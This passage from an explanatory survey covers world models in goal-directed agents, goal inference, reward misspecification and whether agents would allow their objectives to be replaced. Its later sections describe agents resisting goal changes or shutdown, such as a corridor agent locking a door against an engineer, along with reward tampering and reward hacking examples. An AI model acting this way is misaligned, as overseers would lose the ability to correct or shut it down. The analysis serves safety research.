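Richens and colleagues also considered *myopic* agents, which only have to achieve goals on the next step. These agents need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Stepping right is the best way to get from cell 3 to cell 4 whether it works 70% of the time or 7%. They proved that even an optimal myopic agent's choices can't be used to bound any transition probability, so such an agent need not learn a world model.

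The extraction procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent built a model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used it to plan. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
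|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of these agents. The procedure still worked well when the agents did well on average. Goals deeper than 100 barely helped, presumably because the procedure had by then recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. Since these agents were built with explicit models, the experiment does not show that a model-free agent would acquire one.

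### A model without a place of its own

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent plans with this model, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows". A huge lookup table listing a good action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could work out how slippery the ice is from the table's entries, but no single entry would contain that fact.

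Still, an engineer could extract the model and give it to a separate planner with a new reward, leaving the original agent unchanged. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities to recover. A realistic one would have far more, so extracting its model would require much more efficient methods.

Handling new goals also requires less knowledge than handling a changed environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, one of which affects the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which variable is the cause, but if something interferes with one of them, it may need to know.

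### Skill that varies from place to place

Requiring an agent to stay within a single failure rate for all goals is demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for any limit below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can compound over a long sequence. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal would do 37% as well as possible on a sequence of 100, and less than 1% as well on a sequence of 500. Similarly, the agent with 10,001 steps and a failure rate of 0.99 would have to do about 99.95% as well as possible on each step, so it is much more capable than its failure rate suggests.

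Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent passes, its choices determine the transition's probability more precisely than the earlier theorem guarantees. At depth 100 in their experiment, the maximum error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound. But the tester must already have a good estimate of the true probability to decide whether the agent passes, so the method can check an agent's knowledge but can't be used to learn about an unknown environment.

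In one experiment, a key and a door were placed in a 625-state maze at transitions where the agent had passed, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. An agent can therefore fail at a new objective because it models the relevant part of the environment badly.

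### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if part of the state is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to this case and to agents that choose actions at random, provided the failure rate is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that if the agent's policy is not random, simpler bets are enough, such as whether the next few attempts will all succeed or all fail.

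The extension covers an agent that sees the same thing in every state. Because the goals have no time limit, this agent can complete the ten attempts on the ice by moving at random, and it needs knowledge only for its opening bet. The goals refer to true states that the agent cannot see, so it may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what it observes, such an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

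Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must remember to predict its future observations. Suppose a robot facing a closed cupboard has to bet on whether opening it will reveal a cup. It should bet yes if it put the cup there earlier and no if it put the cup elsewhere. The view is the same in both cases, so a robot that bets well must have a memory that distinguishes them. Nayebi proved a general version of this for agents that do well on average, even if they sometimes fail or act at random.

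Good performance on these bets doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can call for the same choices. Yes-or-no bets only partly reveal even the predictions, since they show whether the agent should expect an outcome but not how strongly. Comparing each outcome with lotteries at various odds reveals the probability itself. Nayebi also stresses that to perform well, an agent can be forced to make only the distinctions that its tasks test, which fits the example of the value-equivalent model that ignores a box.

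Two other papers vary the assumptions. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav let the experimenter restart the environment to test the agent repeatedly from the same or a similar history. These tests are used to recover a model of the agent's observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their task or environment, so any model has to be in their memory of what has happened so far.

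### Inferring the goal instead of the model

Richens and colleagues place their theorem alongside two older problems. Each starts from two of the same three things and looks for the third.

| Problem | Starts from | Looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
| Recovering a world model | Policy and goals | World model |

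*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually a person's. Researchers use it partly because handwritten rewards can encourage unintended behaviour. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score highly by driving in circles and crashing, and never finished the course.

Some ambiguity remains even if the person acts optimally. Behaviour does not reveal the overall scale of the rewards, which is harmless. Different goals may also call for the same behaviour in one environment, but observing the person in enough different environments can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a problem that further observation cannot solve. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward $R$ and the *planner* $p$, the rule that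 turns a reward into a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward. If an agent in the corridor always walks right, at least four explanations fit its behavior.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching cell 5 | Chooses the best plan |
| −1 for reaching cell 5 | Chooses the worst plan |
| None | Walks right whatever the reward is |
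| 1 for every step right | Takes the largest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy. The explanations in the last two rows add almost nothing to that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row is the first with both signs reversed, so the two are about equally simple, although the agent has opposite goals in them.

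A realistic account of a person would probably be more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is more complex, but they do not prove it. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation has a very short name.

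They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. People presumably share such assumptions, since they routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree.

The theorem about world models avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the goals and assumes that the agent is reasonably good at achieving them. Without that assumption, a similar ambiguity returns. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, an agent that walks right when told to reach cell 1 may be ignoring the goal, or it may have learned the effects of left and right the wrong way round. Similarly, concluding that the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right requires assuming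 that it was competently pursuing some goal.

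## Whether these agents show that goals and competence separate

Agents with a replaceable objective are the closest thing to an experimental test of the wider claim that people can change or damage an AI system's goals without affecting its competence, and vice versa. Inferring that claim from these agents requires five premises.

1. Some capable agents take their objective at a place that an engineer can change on its own.
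2. These agents stay competent over a wide range of new objectives.
3. The learned values and policies behind their skill also carry over.
4. All this still holds in large systems with broad training.
5. What is true of these agents is true of systems that nobody gave such a place.

The premises about learned values and about systems without a place for the goal are the weakest.

### Possible agents and trained agents

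The *orthogonality thesis*, proposed by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent that only wants to count grains of sand can still be extremely intelligent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

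*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it any of a very broad range of goals. It then extends the second claim to any superintelligence people could build, directly or indirectly.

These claims are about which agents could exist, and they leave open whether anyone can change an existing agent's goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even if we knew how to build the intelligence.

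Soemers and colleagues trained Hex programs of the same design for two opposite goals. Each program became skilled at its own goal, as the orthogonality thesis predicts, but neither won a game when it had to play for the other's goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to what it calls an absolute separation of intelligence and values. It argues that a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic because the scenario depends on that separation. The paper counts heuristics as part of intelligence, and the separation failed in the heuristics of the Hex programs. However, this is a better objection to re-aiming an existing agent than to Bostrom's thesis, because a paperclip maximiser would only need heuristics that are good for making paperclips, not ones that serve every goal.

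### The premises one at a time

Some agents keep their objective separate from their other parts. In *DINO-WM*, for example, an engineer can change the goal image without changing anything else. This isn't true of every agent with a goal input, since TD-MPC2 feeds its task embedding into all five of its parts, including the one that predicts motion.

The range of goals these agents can pursue competently depends on what their training covered. Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of agents trained separately on each task, which is good evidence that goals and competence separate within one environment. The evidence from unfamiliar tasks is weaker, since Newt did poorly on them without fine-tuning. An agent also cannot represent some objectives at all, such as moving a box that its latent state leaves out.

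Learned values and policies are the main difficulty in separating goals from competence, because they can still reflect an old objective after it has been replaced. Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's search depends on a policy prior, which its old objective shaped. In the LoCA experiments, some planners with correct rewards still acted on outdated values.

A defender of the separation can reply that an agent can plan without learned values, as *DINO-WM* does, or that it can learn values for many objectives at once and rely on generalization. Planning without learned values works if the planner can search far enough ahead to reach the goal, but the planners of Tamassia and colleagues never reached the hardest goals in the large 3D rooms. With either reply, the defender concedes that the agent's model of the environment carries over to a new objective more easily than the rest of its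 skill. An agent that chooses its actions mostly by searching a model will therefore lose less skill when its objective is swapped than one that relies on habits.

A larger system with broader training may well be easier to redirect to a new objective, but only if its training made the objective informative. The training of many of the robot policies that neglected their instructions did not meet this condition.

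The argument has the least support when it is extended to systems that have no separate input for a goal. Designers deliberately made the objective separate in these agents, but a language model acquires its goals in training. The agents are therefore no evidence that a language model's goals can be separated from its competence. *Goals Without Authors*, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, explains that a model that learns to imitate human text also learns to imitate people pursuing goals, and that later reinforcement learning can add other goals, so nobody has written down the goals that result.

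*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) tried to read goals directly from weights. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier failed, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

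This makes it hard to find a goal by inspecting weights, but it's weak evidence that goals have no location in the network. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a weak sense. Networks with hidden units can also compute the same function with those units in a different order, so a goal could be hard to identify from raw weights even if it had a location. The Craftax transplants gave an agent a new objective by changing at most 1% of its weights, which suggests that goals can be localized, although the transplants required a copy already trained on that objective.

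### What breaks when one part fails

Damage to the objective and damage to competence have different effects. Deleting the reward predictor from a trained PlaNet agent leaves the planner with no way to score its plans, so it acts arbitrarily. The dynamics model still predicts as accurately as before, because it does not use the reward predictor's output. In Dreamer, the same deletion does not even change the agent's behaviour until training resumes.

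Damage to the model affects many goals at once. Suppose the corridor agent's table wrongly records that a step right from cell 3 leads nowhere. The planner then cannot find a route from cell 1, 2 or 3 to cell 4 or 5, so it fails on six of the 20 combinations of start and goal. It can still reach any goal to its left. Damage to an encoder, which every prediction depends on, would make the agent worse at pursuing every goal.

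The asymmetry arises because the reward predictor takes the latent state as input, while after training the latent state is computed without the reward predictor. Faults in the model therefore spread to the objective. If a damaged encoder represents cell 4 as cell 5, an intact reward predictor gives a reward in the wrong cell, and the agent behaves as if its goal had changed.

*On Goal-Models* suggests that this dependence may be quite general. It proposes treating a goal as a model of how the world should be, of the same type as a model of how the world is. *DINO-WM* is close to a literal example, because it uses the same encoder for the goal image and the current view. A fault in the encoder therefore distorts both encodings, while a bad goal image leaves the encoder intact.

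When trained without reward, DreamerV3 still learned a usable model by reconstructing its observations, but TD-MPC2 learned nothing useful. If an agent keeps learning after its objective changes, it also visits different places, and its model may become less accurate for those it no longer visits. The model therefore remains accurate without the original objective only if it learned from something other than reward and later training doesn't overwrite what it learned.

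Whether goals and competence separate matters for safety because removing a harmful goal may leave a capable model that someone else can combine with a new goal. Damaging the model leaves an agent with much the same objective but less ability to achieve it.

### Rewards that contain knowledge of the world

Knowledge about how to reach the goal can also end up in the objective. Suppose a designer wants the corridor agent to learn faster and adds a bonus of 0.3 each time it enters cell 4, because cell 4 is on the way to the goal at cell 5. Walking straight to the goal from cell 3 now earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

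Adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a safe way to do it. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for every transition:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains nothing by going back and forth, because the terms cancel along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The potentials may contain a detailed map of the corridor, but they affect only how fast the agent learns, not which policy is best. This is true even if the goal moves and the designer forgets to update the potentials.

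Rewards learned from people lack this protection. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes vegetables will keep serving them even if it could find a healthy ice cream. Her choice reflected a belief that vegetables are healthier, and the assistant has stored that belief as a goal.

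To measure this kind of error, Marklund and colleagues compare the learned reward $\hat r$ with the true reward $r$ and the optimal value function $V^*$:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

The constants $c>0$ and $k$ only rescale the reward. $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the learned reward treats value as reward. Because $V^*$ depends on the dynamics, the objective contains knowledge of the environment whenever $\beta$ is above zero.

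Even a small $\beta$ can be disastrous in an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a final state with a large reward $M$, and returns to the start. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

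Now suppose the learned reward gives 5 for the middle state because that state leads to the final one. Under this reward, completing cycles earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, this happens whenever $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

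They also showed how ordinary reward learning can produce the error. People tend to choose between two short pieces of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen afterwards, but a common learning method assumes they consider only the rewards within each piece. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns $V^*$ itself, up to a constant.

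Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect their definition to be too strict for most real learned rewards. Still, a reward of this kind is poorly suited to reuse in another agent or environment, because it can become wrong when the world changes even if people's aims do not.

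### Whether an agent would allow the swap

The agents in all the experiments had no way to prevent a change of objective. Bostrom expects a capable agent to have a reason to resist such a change, to protect its present goals, and the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument. Bostrom allows exceptions, though. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could verify this and would then be willing to trade with it.

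*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) made the argument precise for agents that can rewrite themselves. It distinguishes three types of agent by how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
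| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will then rate every future as perfect. A realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would no longer try to win. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may change itself for the worse by accident.

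Two of the value functions differ only in the policy that they assume for later steps:

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{now}}}\right], \qquad Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the current utility function, which also defines both values $V$, and $\pi_{\text{next}}$ is the policy the agent will have after its action.

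Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 3 with its goal at cell 5. After the agent's next step, an engineer will come in and move the goal to cell 1, unless the agent uses that step to lock the door. An ignorant agent expects to keep walking right even if the goal moves. It values stepping right at 0.9 and locking the door at 0.81, so it steps right and the engineer moves the goal. A realistic agent predicts that it will turn round after the goal moves, which is worth nothing under its present goal, so it locks the door.

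Both agents have the same goal and the same knowledge of the corridor, and the objective is equally easy to find in each agent's code. Whether someone can replace an agent's objective is therefore a separate question from whether the agent will let them.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement won't change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful changes to the agent itself. Their model doesn't include other people changing the agent, so they infer only informally that it would resist its designers. They describe this resistance as a drawback of realistic agents and connect it with corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that accepts correction. Soares and colleagues at MIRI studied that problem using a shutdown button.

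A goal-conditioned policy is more like the ignorant agent. In ordinary training, its goal stays the same throughout an episode and no action can change it, so the policy's value estimates are based on it continuing to pursue that goal. Training has never rewarded it for protecting the goal input. The planners in *DINO-WM* and *V-JEPA 2* are similar because they predict what happens to objects but not to their own goal image.

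Different training could change this. If some episodes included an attempt to replace the goal but the reward still depended on the original one, training would favour blocking the attempt. If the reward depended only on the latest goal, training would instead favour actions that lead to the agent being given easy goals, which resembles hedonism. Nobody has run this comparison on the agents described here.

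A more competent agent may also learn how its goal is set. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have learned how its environment works, and in a realistic deployment that environment includes the people and computers that set its goal. But this knowledge is not enough to make the agent resist changes to its goal. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could model changes to itself correctly and still choose actions by the "ignorant" value function, which doesn't take those changes into account.

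*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also distinguishes agents that consider future changes to their reward function when planning from agents that do not. In one of its examples, the best policy for an agent of the first type is to avoid the user, stay away from the parameters of its reward function and keep gathering rocks. Designers who want a swappable agent therefore have a reason to prefer one that ignores such changes when planning, although it might fail to protect itself from accidental changes.

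An agent may also resist shutdown for reasons other than protecting its goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent whose designers want it to shut down, but whose learned reward also gives credit for steps towards shutting down. It could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. LawZero links the shutdown resistance researchers have observed in AI systems to imitation, since the people who wrote the training text generally did not want to die. So a system that resists shutdown isn't necessarily a realistic planner.

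### Three views of where the goal should be

Yann LeCun wants to build agents around a separate objective. In the architecture LeCun (2023) presented, a planner searches for actions whose predicted results minimise two kinds of objective. A user can change the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, but the guardrail objectives, which enforce safety, are fixed. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not have the predicted outcome.

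That exception allows learned values. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic that predicts its future values. If the intrinsic cost never changes, swapping the agent's other objectives does not make the critic out of date. But LeCun's original proposal also lets another module adjust the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times, and the critic's predictions would then have to change too.

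In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts the architecture for the sake of argument and asks what to write in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that an AI that avoids a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it realises that people might not recharge it. A learned measure of human joy might give its best scores to people on a permanent heroin drip. LeCun also requires that the intrinsic cost be closed to external modification, which would prevent drift but would also prevent the designers from correcting it if they got it wrong.

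Such designs may also perform worse than less modular ones. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes an agent modelled on EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero, with a world model trained only to predict observations. A separate program would infer a person's utility function from that model, and a search would then choose actions to maximise it. The paper lists two serious objections. The first is that training all the parts together may produce more capable systems, although according to the paper separate parts should need less data. The second is that the heuristics that speed up the search may develop goals of their own. One of the paper's contributors later came to see unintended goals inside the learned parts as the main problem with the approach.

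Bengio (2025) wants to leave the goal out, and *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a research programme, Scientist AI, that aims to separate goals completely from understanding of the world. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and they want to maximise intelligence and limit the other two.

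Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how to train such a system:

1. A program rewrites ordinary text as reports of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain author wrote this, so the predictor can learn about the author without adopting the claim or the author's goals.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability of statements, given a fixed dataset. No training signal depends on what happens after anyone uses its predictions, a condition they call *consequence-invariance*.
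3. Any agency goes into separate code that people can audit. The predictor also estimates the harm that an output would cause, and the system withholds the output if the estimate is too high.

The first step addresses the fault that appeared in Oasis, whose model of Minecraft probably mixed the players' goals into its dynamics.

Consequence-invariance is supposed to stop the predictor from acquiring goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that even a pure predictor could have an incentive to steer events if that made its predictions come true. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training never rewards it for bringing any of them about. Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

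$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The predictors are grouped by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises this at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but have not measured them. They specify what the text-rewriting program must do but do not provide one. The bound does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

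A critic of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on this design, doubts that predictors and agents are so clearly distinct. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if someone labels its outputs "moves". The same is nearly true of AlphaZero's network, which rates moves for a search to consider. Such a classifier's ratings already assume that the aim is to win. But a predictor that could identify both the moves that lead to a win and those that lead to a loss would need only a short additional program to pursue either outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor inside an agent, and their guarantee covers only goals that arise within the predictor itself.

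Some alignment researchers question whether reward is a trained agent's goal. On their view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin learns to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it. It may come to pursue clean floors, or just the sequence of movements, without representing the reward. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to go right, fits this description well.

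The view applies best to model-free agents, whose finished policies do not use the reward function. It applies less well to PlaNet, which scores every plan by predicted reward and so does optimise reward. Language models may be an intermediate case. Their pretraining text includes discussion of reward, so reinforcement learning could then strengthen reasoning that aims at the reward itself.

If this account is right, giving a model-free agent a new reward function trains it further rather than swapping its objective. The result then depends on what the agent had already learned to pursue, as it did for Brown and Young's maze agents.
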